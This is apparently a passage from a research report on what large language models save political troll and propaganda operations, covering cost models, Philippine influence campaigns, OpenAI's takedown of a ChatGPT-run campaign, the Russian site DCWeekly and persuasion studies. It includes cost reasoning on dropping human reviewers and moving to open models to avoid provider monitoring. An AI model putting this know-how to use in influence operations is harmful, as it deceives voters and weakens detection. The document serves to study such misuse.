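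Some operators have switched away from ChatGPT, apparently including the people behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, whom it refused to help. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516, which spreads invented or slanted news through a network of websites called CopyCop, and finds that the Llama 3 family most likely wrote the texts. Other operators still appear in OpenAI's reports. Musser expected that propagandists might settle for an easy-to-use tool even when a cheaper one exists, and pointed out that deepfakes stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology became available. Monitoring is still useful for catching these operators and learning what they are doing, which is how the Rybar price list became public.

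An operator may have to spend some money up front to use an open model well. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 on fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the desired output). This pays off after about 130,000 posts if the monitored alternative is equally good and has a 0.1% chance of detection per draft. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, the estimated cost of GPT-3, pays off only after about 410 million posts, even if every draft is usable, because the fine-tuned open model is so cheap by comparison. That is far more posts than in any network Twitter disclosed.

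### Cheaper tokens, same wages

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and Musser counts about 40 tokens to a post. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4's output, which comes to about a quarter of a cent per post. Musser's range for this cost (IC) goes up to 2.4 cents to allow for operators who run their own models inefficiently.

In late 2026 OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, was listed at $0.50 per million output tokens, which makes a 40-token post 120 times cheaper than it was with GPT-4. That price dates from 22 September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had cut the output price of the previous Luna to $1.20. Even the most capable model on OpenAI's *Compare models* page in December, at $40, cost less than GPT-4 had. In the spring, Google charged $1.50 for the output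 of its budget model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and also offered a free tier.

Customers pay for the prompt and any hidden reasoning the model does before it answers, as well as for the output. A generous allowance is a 500-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of reasoning per draft. With that allowance, GPT-6 Luna costs about 0.06 cents a draft, or roughly $500 for the whole 650,000-post campaign, including the drafts the reviewer rejects. The campaign now costs about $70,000 instead of $78,000. Nearly all of the $70,000 is the reviewer's wages, so a free model would save the operator only another $500.

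Cheaper tokens make a bigger difference where wages are very low. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of LLMs that debate people, uses wages equivalent to $0.50 to $0.80 an hour in its cost comparison, based on reporting about scam operations and state campaigns. At $0.50 an hour, with everything else as in the example, an LLM that cost 1 cent a draft would have saved 47% of the cost of writing, compared with about 72% at late-2026 prices. So the fall in prices has probably helped operations in poor countries more than the Russian ones that Musser had in mind.

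Without a reviewer, the example campaign would cost less than $400. Several widely quoted comparisons leave the reviewer out, which is why their savings look so much larger than Musser's. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* estimates that ten articles a day cost about $4,500 a month with human writers, 30 cents with Gemini and $9 with Llama 3 70B on a rented machine. Adding a reviewer who works five times as fast as the writers and keeps three quarters of the drafts would raise the 30 cents to about $1,200. *Tailored Truths* estimates that an AI debate costs under half a cent and is 28 to 147 times more cost-effective than low-paid human labour. But each debate took participants about 15 minutes, and a supervisor following each one live would spend as much time as a human debater. Most of the saving in live conversation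 therefore disappears unless the operator leaves the model unsupervised.

An operator can do without the reviewer if a bad post does less damage than catching it would cost. In the example, reviewing costs 8 cents a draft and one draft in four is bad, so catching each bad one costs 32 cents. If 99% of drafts were usable, it would cost $8. As models improve and more drafts are usable, reviewing becomes harder to justify, and this matters more than the saving on discarded drafts.

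Musser thought in 2023 that full automation might already be workable for campaigns meant only to drown out a story. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) goes further and concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach even with small models. Its main test measures how consistently a model stays in character, which is little help in estimating how often it writes something that would embarrass the client. That consistency may also make the accounts easier to detect.

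Operators who don't check AI output carefully enough leave traces of its use. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because someone had passed on its output without reading it. *Propaganda Forensics* found leftover prompts in the CopyCop texts. A slip like this can expose a whole network, and the operator then has to replace the accounts. That may cost a few dollars for a network of throwaway accounts, but much more for a persona built up over years.

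### Where the model fits badly

The wages and quotas in Musser's model are Russian, and he warns that they may not apply elsewhere. Under the formula, different wages and quotas would change the dollar savings much more than the percentage savings.

Unpaid writers are a bigger problem for the model. If w is zero, as it was in effect for many of the Serbian party's commenters, an LLM can't make a post any cheaper. It could still help these people vary their posts or post more, as in the example, where the worker goes from 10 posts an hour to 37.5. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub uses AI to write a different version of a message for each supporter to post from their own verified account. Once the hub exists, thousands of unique messages cost next to nothing, and the party gets the variety that Castle's organizers had to beg for.

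Copypasta is cheaper than human writing, so an LLM saves less when it replaces pasting. At 37.5 posts an hour, the reviewer in the example produces one every 96 seconds, and pasting a ready-made text takes much less time. Musser argues that his quotas come from real workplaces and so already include whatever pasting the staff did. He also thinks his model understates the advantage of LLMs, because varied text is harder to trace. That seems right, but for an operation that moves from pasting to an LLM, the benefit then comes from fewer suspensions and more convincing posts, and the writing itself may cost more than before.

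The model also covers only short posts. An LLM that writes good tweets may write usable news articles less often, and reviewers would also have to spend time touching up images. For live speech, computing becomes a significant cost. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live voice model and bills some of the computing separately, so an hour costs at least $3. That is more than Cyber Front Z offered its commenters, so at such wages, using GPT-Live to talk to voters costs more than hiring people to do it.

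### Writing's share of the budget

Musser suggests that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content they post. He leaves accounts out of his analysis because he assumes an established operation that already has them. That is reasonable for deciding whether such an operation should adopt an LLM, but it can't show how much cheaper the whole operation becomes.

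For that, the rule is simple:

saving on the whole budget = writing's share of the budget × saving on writing

If the $260,000 in the example is a fifth of a $1.3 million budget, a 70% saving on writing cuts the total by 14%, to about $1.12 million. Removing the reviewer too would cut it to about $1.04 million. If writing is only a tenth of the budget, the 70% saving cuts the total by 7%. At the Internet Research Agency, where wages seem to have taken about half of the budget, even a 70% cut in the whole wage bill would have reduced the total by only about 35%.

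The savings can buy only a limited amount of extra output. If the client keeps the budget at $1.3 million and spends the $182,000 on more posts, and accounts and distribution cost the same per post as before, the operator can produce about 16% more posts. If the accounts could carry any number of posts at no extra cost, the operator could produce more than three times as many as before. Most operations fall between the two, depending on how quickly platforms suspend their accounts.

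## The Philippines, 2016 to 2025

Outsiders rarely know how much of a troll operation's budget goes on writing. That share is easier to estimate in the Philippines than in most countries, because researchers and reporters have interviewed the strategists, influencers and paid trolls who share the money. They began after Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 with the help of a social media campaign. They have since followed the business through the 2019 midterms, the 2022 presidential election, which Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won, and the 2025 midterms, the only one of these elections held after the release of ChatGPT.

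### Strategists, influencers and fake-account operators

*Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (Ong and Cabañes, 2019) describes in detail how the trade works. The research began with interviews with six strategists, five influencers and nine people who ran fake accounts, conducted between December 2016 and December 2017 and published in 2018. The researchers found the first few interviewees through contacts in advertising who had worked on the 2016 campaigns, and those people introduced them to others. Some interviewees shared the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could check what they had said against what they had posted. The interviews show how the jobs fit together but not how many people do them. The interviewees also kept quiet about how clients financed the campaigns, so most of the figures below come from later work.

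Most of the strategists at the top run small advertising or public relations agencies and also have ordinary corporate clients. They agree on the aims with the politician, write the main messages, plan when to release them and hire everyone else. The influencers run anonymous accounts that have 50,000 to 2 million followers and mostly post jokes, celebrity news or inspirational quotes. They turn the strategists' messages into posts their followers will share. At the bottom, fake-account operators join Facebook groups and post the messages there, often by pasting a script, to make the candidate look popular.

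The strategists whom Ong and Cabañes met were wary of bots and preferred human writers who knew the current slang and jokes, but the quality of the writing varied. Several operators took turns running one strategist's fake account, which posed as a classy, well-educated young woman. One of them spoiled the character by posting a beach photo with a caption in broken English. An LLM would have corrected that caption almost for free.

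In the most common arrangement that Ong and Cabañes found, a politician's chief of staff, rather than a hired strategist, makes the office staff run fake accounts on top of their normal jobs, without extra pay. If the politician is in office, the government already pays the staff's salaries, as it did for many of the Serbian party's commenters.

Pay elsewhere varies a great deal. In the table, 1,000 pesos is worth roughly $18 to $20.

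| Job | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Anonymous influencer, 2019 | About 30,000 pesos a month, or more if posts do well |
| Fake-account operator, 2019 | Up to $1,000 a month; some trolls get $1 a post |
| Paid troll, 2022 | 30,000 to 100,000 pesos a month |
| Writer at a clickbait company, before 2019 | About 13,000 pesos a month |
| Researcher or community manager at the same company | About 6,000 pesos a month |
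| Politician's office staff | Nothing extra |

Cabañes gave the influencer figure at a conference in August 2019, according to the news site Rappler. The 2019 figures for operators come from the Los Angeles Times' *Troll armies, a growth industry in the Philippines*. Channel NewsAsia's *Trolls for hire in Philippines* (2022) cites Philippine news reports for the later range and compares it with an average wage of about 16,500 pesos in 2020. By these figures, influencers earn no more than the worst-paid trolls, although they rank above them. This may be because many influencers do the work part-time and the range describes what a troll could earn.

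The clickbait company was Twinmark Media Enterprises, which Facebook banned shortly before the 2019 campaign. Ong and Cabañes give the lowest salary there as both 600 pesos and €106, but €106 is about 6,000 pesos. Twinmark earned perhaps 400 million pesos over four years from advertising on its pages. Its staff spent their days writing and repackaging stories, and an LLM could take over more of that work than of a troll's.

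Channel NewsAsia interviewed a troll it called Sharon, who had to make at least 150 shares a day. If she earned 30,000 pesos for 22 days' work, each share cost about 9 pesos, or less than 20 cents. An LLM could save little of that cost, as with the retweets in Serbia and Turkey.

### What clients pay

*Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, written by the journalist Regine Cabato for the Influence Industry Project, cites an Oxford Internet Institute estimate that Duterte's 2016 social media campaign cost $200,000. It also gives an estimate of 1.5 billion pesos for the political influence industry in 2022, which is about $27 million (Cabato's conversion to €45.6 million is much too high). The second figure is more than a hundred times the first, but it covers influencers supporting all the main candidates, while the first covers only one candidate's campaign.

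The 1.5 billion comes from Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2023), in *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections*. They used 18 indicators of covert campaigning to identify 1,425 influencer accounts on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Twitter that were active between October 2021 and May 2022, and multiplied the number of posts by a price per post. Political influencers have no standard rates, so the team obtained a PR firm's records of what commercial brands had paid more than 300 influencers and worked out how the price rose with follower count. To be cautious, they applied the TikTok rates, which were the lowest, to every platform.

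The estimate is what the posts would have cost at commercial rates, which may differ from what anyone paid. Some of the 1,425 accounts may have belonged to volunteers, but the estimate includes their posts at the same rates. It excludes strategists' fees, the wages of fake-account operators and whatever the influencers earned from the platforms.

Gaw and colleagues also tried assuming that the most expensive quarter of accounts received a fixed fee, which lowered the total to about 600 million pesos ($10.9 million). They call this a what-if analysis, but it fits the interviews better than the 1.5 billion estimate. Over eight months, 1.5 billion pesos works out to about 130,000 pesos a month per account, and 600 million to about 53,000. The influencers in Cabañes's interviews reported about 30,000. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since one influencer can have several accounts and prices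 may have risen after 2019.

In the 600 million version, 351 million goes to accounts that supported Marcos and 135 million to those that supported his main rival, Leni Robredo. Marcos declared no spending on Facebook ads, while Robredo spent more on them than any other candidate. Gaw and colleagues warn that they can't confirm that an influencer who openly supported a candidate was working for that candidate, so these figures don't establish that Marcos's campaign bought influencers instead of ads.

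Influencers charge an average of about 10,000 to 16,000 pesos per post (roughly $190 to $300), depending on the platform, while some trolls get $1. A video takes longer to make than a comment, but most of the gap reflects the influencer's followers, whom the brands in the PR firm's records were paying to reach. Generating text for free would therefore hardly change an influencer's price.

The only evidence of strategists' fees is what they themselves have said. Some told Cabañes that they got about 30 million pesos for a three-month campaign, or 10 million a month. In 2019, The Washington Post's *Why crafty Internet trolls in the Philippines may be coming to a website* reported that the head of a troll firm said politicians paid him $38,000 to $57,000 a month (about 2 to 3 million pesos) on retainers of up to eight months. "Rosa", a strategist who said two presidential candidates had hired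 her in 2022, told Channel NewsAsia that a small job for a client in a key city cost 300,000 to 500,000 pesos a month and a "moderate" national one 800,000 to a million. These fees presumably cover very different amounts of work.

The head of the troll firm also made clients supply a SIM card for every fake account and asked for 15 days to prepare before a campaign. An LLM might write the harmless early posts that make a new account look real, but clients would still have to supply the SIM cards.

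### The strategists' share

Cabañes told Channel NewsAsia that the strategists keep around 75 to 80% of the money, which leaves at most about a quarter for everyone else. If all of that quarter paid for writing, and AI cut the cost of writing by 70%, as in Musser's model when three quarters of the drafts are usable, the total budget would fall by about 18%. If the strategists kept 80%, it would fall by 14%.

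The larger saving is about 5 million pesos on a 30-million-peso campaign. The real saving would almost certainly be smaller, because the influencers' fees partly pay for access to their followers, and the operators spend much of their time pasting and sharing. If only half of the remaining quarter paid for writing, the budget would fall by about 9%.

The client might not see any of these savings. A strategist who charged the same fee would keep 92.5 pesos in every 100 instead of 75, a raise of almost a quarter. That alone is a good reason to adopt AI. Competition could eventually push fees down, but Rosa did not sound worried. She said that politicians needed her team more than her team needed them.

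The 75 to 80% figure is one researcher's estimate, and Cabañes didn't say whether strategists pay for things like accounts, software and office space out of their share. Whether they do doesn't affect the 18% limit, which depends only on how much is left for writing. But the limit assumes that AI doesn't lower any costs within the strategists' share, and in the best-documented Philippine case, a firm used AI for some of the strategist's work.

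### Operation "High Five"

By 2025 the Marcos and Duterte families, who had run together in 2022, were enemies. Vice President Sara Duterte had threatened on a livestream to have President Marcos killed, and in March his government arrested her father, former president Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court. In June, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing company in Makati. According to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), the users were running a campaign that praised Marcos and attacked the vice president.

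They first had ChatGPT analyze social media posts about political events, especially those involving Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. Then they asked for large batches of comments on each theme, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most comments were no more than ten words long. Finally, they had it write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for current and future clients.

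In the pitches, the users boasted that they had created five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. OpenAI found all five, which seem to have started posting in mid-February, three months before the vote. The channels posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other TikTok accounts posted the ChatGPT comments under them. On Facebook, the operation posted its comments under news reports from mainstream outlets. OpenAI doesn't mention the operation using AI to make the videos.

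OpenAI counted at least thousands of comments. None of those it found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most got none. It put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, the second-lowest of six. Engagement is a somewhat imperfect measure of the Facebook comments' success, because the users' prompts show that they wanted to flood the comment sections, which can work even if nobody likes the comments. OpenAI judged that they had at best partly succeeded.

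ChatGPT probably didn't save the operation much on comments. If it wrote 5,000 of them, one person could have written as many in 25 shifts at Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 a shift. Even at the top troll salary of 100,000 pesos a month, that labor would cost about 4% of what Rosa would charge for three months of a moderate national campaign. Comm&Sense's actual fee is unknown. ChatGPT also saves little time on each of these short comments, since somebody still has to post it. The number of comments is not remarkable either. Sharon's quota came to more than 3,000 shares a month, although sharing is quicker than commenting.

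ChatGPT may have saved more time on choosing themes and pitching to clients. In the hierarchy that Ong and Cabañes describe, strategists do this work and take most of the money. But politicians also pay them for their contacts, discretion and track record. A better-written pitch could help a firm win a client without making the campaign cheaper.

OpenAI also saw ordinary marketing material among the ChatGPT outputs, which suggests a PR firm with several clients. Businesses of this kind already ran Philippine troll operations in 2016, so the case isn't evidence of a new kind of operator. OpenAI didn't name the client, and nothing it published shows that Marcos or his government paid for the work. After the ban, the users tried several times to get back in.

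Comm&Sense had not replied to a request for comment when the Inquirer reported the ban in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*, and it appears not to have replied publicly since. The company's website and social media pages later went offline, according to the Influence Industry Project.

### Copypasta and AI in the 2025 midterms

Operators were changing their methods between elections well before they had LLMs, often in response to the platforms. *From Disinformation to Influence Operations* (Fallorina, Lanuza et al., 2023) describes a 2016 campaign led by parody accounts and bloggers with huge followings. After platforms began removing more content and accounts, strategists moved to influencers with smaller audiences, who were harder to catch and whose followers trusted them more. Written text was becoming a smaller part of the work by 2022, when the new participants included academics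 who defended politicians' policies, TikTok creators, and a sitting senator who published professional parody sketches attacking her brother's opponents.

Cabato sees this process reversing in 2025. In 2019, a troll farm employee told her that the platforms' crackdown was forcing staff to post non-political material from their fake accounts and to reword messages individually. By 2025, she writes for the Influence Industry Project, campaigns were returning to generic copy-and-paste posts because Facebook's progress in catching coordinated accounts had stalled. After the vote, for instance, identical posts credited Duterte with a popular free-tuition law that the opposition senator Bam Aquino had written. Cabato adds that AI now speeds up this work by producing deepfakes and customized text.

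Customized text is the opposite of copypasta, but the two parts of her account can both be true if operators customize text mainly to avoid removal. An operator who no longer expects Facebook to remove copied posts has little reason to reword them, even if an LLM makes rewording nearly free. Weaker enforcement would then make LLMs less useful for this purpose. Platforms were still removing some accounts, though. TikTok reported taking down a million accounts and three networks in the two months before the vote. Some of the identical posts may also have come from sincere supporters.

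Cabato offers little evidence for the claim about AI. The fact-checking group Vera Files traced false claims of mass resignations in the police and army to a handful of accounts whose formulaic wording suggested AI use. Pro-Duterte TikTok users posted AI-generated images of monuments that don't exist and of Duterte as a baby. These examples and High Five show that people used AI, but not how much faster or cheaper it made their work.

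Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026), researchers at the University of the Philippines, were more cautious. *Chasing the Wind* calls the use of generative AI in the election's online propaganda "nascent", based on six months of fieldwork in the provinces that included interviews, focus groups and online observation, with detailed case studies of the cities of Laoag and Cebu. It also describes a progression during the election, from cartoon-like greetings that politicians posted before the campaign, to coordinated attacks on particular political camps, to larger operations between the main national factions. Those larger operations seem inconsistent with the description "nascent".

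Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The fieldwork ended in March, around the time of Duterte's arrest, so it missed most of the wave of false stories that followed. High Five had been running for only a few weeks by then. Lanuza and colleagues were also studying local influence work and did not try to measure how much of the content came from AI. Their term "nascent" is believable for Laoag and Cebu in early 2025, but less informative about national campaigns in May.

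On the evidence so far, AI replaced some comment writing, some image-making and part of the strategists' desk work. Nobody can say whether clients paid less, because there is no 2025 estimate to compare with the one from Gaw and colleagues. Cabato found that operations had largely kept their structure, in which influencers set the message and trolls and real supporters spread it. Politicians also still advertised openly. Senate candidate Camille Villar spent 25 million pesos on Facebook ads in the last three months before the vote, nearly as much as the 30 million that strategists had quoted to Cabañes for an entire three-month campaign.

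The new operators in Laoag were vloggers. They had formed groups that shared out political work, arranged campaign partnerships and helped set prices, tasks that PR firms handled elsewhere. They could bypass the PR firms because they already had local audiences. Politicians usually paid them informally, in cash or in Facebook Stars, the platform's digital tips, and Facebook's public records of political advertising showed little of this spending. Lanuza and colleagues don't attribute the vloggers' rise to AI.

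## DCWeekly, before and after it adopted AI

DCWeekly was a website that posed as a right-leaning Washington news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Researchers could count its output before and after it switched to using an LLM to write its articles, a comparison the Philippine cases don't offer for any one operation. DCWeekly was not a party operation, however, and it published articles rather than comments.

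In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) linked DCWeekly to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. The site listed 17 journalists, none of whom appears to exist. The photograph of its senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", shows a real author, Judy Batalion.

### Dating the switch

For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, downloaded almost every post on DCWeekly before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023.

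Every DCWeekly story published before September 20 was traceable to one of a few other websites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American outlet, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators had pasted the articles in word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. From September 20, searches for passages of the text found no matches, but many of the stories had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere that day. One article from the first day carried a disclaimer that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Other articles contained leftover notes about instructions to be cynical about the US government or to favour Republicans.

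The date is fairly certain because the wording changed on the same day the first leaked note appeared. Wack and colleagues put the switch near September 23 in one passage, but the difference hardly affects weekly counts.

### More articles

After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the preceding months. Given the total of 22,889 articles, that implies roughly 65 to 80 a day before the switch and 160 to 190 after. Wack and colleagues used the busier months as their baseline because output had dropped substantially in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect.

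The drop is also a reason for caution. The operators may have cut back while they built the new system, or for reasons unrelated to AI. The evidence comes from one switch at one site, with no similar site that kept copying for comparison, and Wack and colleagues accept that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, less than three weeks after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish. That probably accounts for some of the rise but is unlikely to account for most of it.

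A likely explanation is that the LLM gave the operators more articles to work with. It can't be that the LLM saved them work, because pasting an article is easier than getting an LLM to rewrite it. When they copied articles, they needed stories that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few hyperpartisan sources. An LLM could add the slant to a mainstream story or translate a Russian one, and after the switch most stories came from Fox News and Russian state media. The leftover notes also show that the LLM scored articles for importance. It gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. The operators presumably used the scores to help choose what to publish, or automated the choice.

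Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost before or after it adopted AI. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $60 per million tokens of GPT-4 output, 175 articles of 1,000 tokens each would have cost about $10 a day. Human writers would have cost nearly $79,000 a month, based on the estimate of $4,500 a month for ten articles a day in the study of election disinformation. But DCWeekly's operators had never paid writers to produce the copied articles, so AI didn't save them that money. It gave them a large stock of unique text that they had previously done without. The site's output of distinct text grew by much more than 2.4 times, because it had published almost none of its own before. The increase per person is unknown, since nobody has established how many people worked on the site.

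### A wider range of subjects

Wack and colleagues tested whether the site covered more subjects after it adopted AI. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, to split each article among 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each article's split, which is zero if the whole article belongs to one topic and rises as the article spreads across more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after, and it was lower before AI for every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

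This score is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks, because it measures how much each article mixes topics. A site with three articles, one only about tax, one only about football and one only about Ukraine, would score zero.

A second measure, which is easier to interpret, comes from a classifier that scored articles from June and October between 0 and 1 on four subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news, even though the site posed as a Washington paper. The scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. But the site's sources had changed too, and taking stories from Fox News instead of The Gateway Pundit would probably change the subjects it covered whether people or AI rewrote them. Wack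 and colleagues can't say whether the operators wanted the new mix.

### What survey participants thought

Publishing more articles would be worth less if their quality fell. Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles from before the site adopted AI and ten from after, and showed them to 880 Americans. All the articles were about the war in Ukraine, so that the site's change of subjects wouldn't affect the comparison. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

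Articles from both periods increased agreement substantially. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). This implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.05, so AI is unlikely to have reduced the site's credibility much. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis accounted for differences between respondents but apparently not for chance variation in which ten articles were selected.

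The copied articles came from writers at established outlets, so matching them is a respectable result for an early LLM. But the LLM had an easier task than those writers, because it was rewriting existing reporting and didn't have to find a story or build an argument.

### A backdrop for planted stories

The survey's participants were paid to read the articles. Far fewer people may have read them on the site itself, and the operation's successful stories spread by other means. In October 2023 a false story claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. Linvill and Warren traced it to a video in which a woman claimed to be a sacked Cartier intern and showed a receipt. The Italian news site Open found that she was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. Several African news sites ran the story, and the Nigerian paper The Nation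 listed it among its sponsored content. A newly active X account then pushed it in replies to right-leaning influencers, one of whom posted a thread about it that got nearly 750,000 views. Russian media cited The Nation, not DCWeekly.

DCWeekly also ran the story, under Jessica Devlin's name. Wack and colleagues think that its thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to a planted story. AI therefore wrote most of the site's articles but did little to attract its audience.

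After DCWeekly's exposure, similar sites appeared in CopyCop, the network through which Storm-1516 spreads its stories. CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. That is three to four times DCWeekly's rate. CopyCop registered 120 new websites in three days in May 2024, but by early June its new AI-generated articles had received "little to no amplification on social media", according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. Recorded Future's later report, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, found that the network now seemed to be running its own LLMs but had otherwise changed its methods little.

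### What a party could copy

The closest partisan equivalent to DCWeekly is a firm like Twinmark, the Philippine clickbait company. DCWeekly is the best evidence that an LLM can repackage stories for such a firm without putting readers off. A party could now fill a set of friendly-looking local news sites for very little money.

A comment operation would gain less from AI than DCWeekly did. DCWeekly's operators published on their own website, where no platform could suspend them and extra articles needed no extra accounts. Party trolls work on Facebook, TikTok or X, where posting more means maintaining and replacing more accounts, so the figure of 2.4 is a poor guide to what they could achieve. A party campaigning in its own language also has less use for translation. It could still use an LLM to rewrite neutral news in its favor, although some ruling parties, such as Serbia's, already have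 tabloids that publish plenty of favorable coverage.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

The survey on DCWeekly borrowed its method from an earlier experiment with GPT-3, a model far less capable than newer ones. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,221 Americans in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers took six short articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns, on subjects such as US drone strikes and sanctions on Syria. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three versions. Each respondent read articles on two subjects and gave opinions on the other four without reading anything about them. Those opinions served as the control.

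| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| The same, but only the best of three on each subject | 52.7% |

Unedited GPT-3 output did slightly worse than the real propaganda. Either discarding the two failed drafts or improving the prompt was enough to bring the difference within the margin of error. Both steps take little work, since a person reads a draft once or writes a prompt once.

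The 52.7% in the last row is less impressive than it seems because the researchers picked the best articles using the respondents' own answers, which a propagandist would not have before publishing. Choosing the highest of three uncertain results also tends to inflate the figure, and the original propaganda did not get this advantage because it had only one article per subject.

The originals were not a high standard either, since only 52.4% of their readers thought they were well written. Most respondents had probably never considered whether sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, so their opinions were easier to change than opinions about a well-known president would be. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well as GPT-3. That is very likely, but it doesn't mean those models would do much better than people.

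### Newer models, one message at a time

Better models were only modestly more persuasive in single messages. In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed 25,982 Americans one message each of about 200 words, written by one of 24 models or by human researchers (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. No model did significantly better than the human messages, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not significantly beat Qwen1.5-7B, a small open model. Once a model could reliably write coherent text for its assigned side, extra size seemed to add little. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled seven studies of older models and also found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, although results varied a lot between studies (*A meta-analysis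 of the persuasive power of large language models*, 2025).

A more recent experiment comes closer to writing posts and did find an advantage for AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write a paragraph of political opinion. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a version for the same person, who could edit it. In June 2026 the researchers showed both kinds of paragraph to 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale.

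The AI's persuasive advantage ranged from none where it had barely changed how the writer came across to 2.87 points where it had changed this most. These changes were largest for people whose own writing was weak, so an operation with poor writers should gain more from AI than one with good writers.

Some of the changes would make it harder for a troll to pose as different people, such as a retired bus driver on one account and a football fan on another. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer and less angry, and the AI-assisted paragraphs left more uniform impressions than the human-written ones. But the models weren't told to play a character, and an operator who told them to might avoid part of the problem.

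### Newer models in conversation

The strongest study of newer models, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested persuasion through conversation rather than reading. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. In them, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

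The AI's advantage came from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had lost to it and whom they had then coached on it. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

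An advantage that comes from long replies is little use in the ten-word comments that Comm&Sense's ChatGPT users posted under news stories. It matters for the chatbots that the 2023 forecast expected to argue with people one at a time, but the effect was mostly temporary. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

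Studies disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

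Comparisons with ordinary campaigning also depend on how much time people spend. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns, with over 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never start such a conversation.

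AI therefore lets a troll operation produce more of the posts and articles that make up most of its work, at roughly equal quality, or slightly better quality where its human writers are weak. So far, AI has been clearly more persuasive only in long conversations, and an operator has to find people willing to have them.

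## Rwanda and Ghana in the 2024 elections

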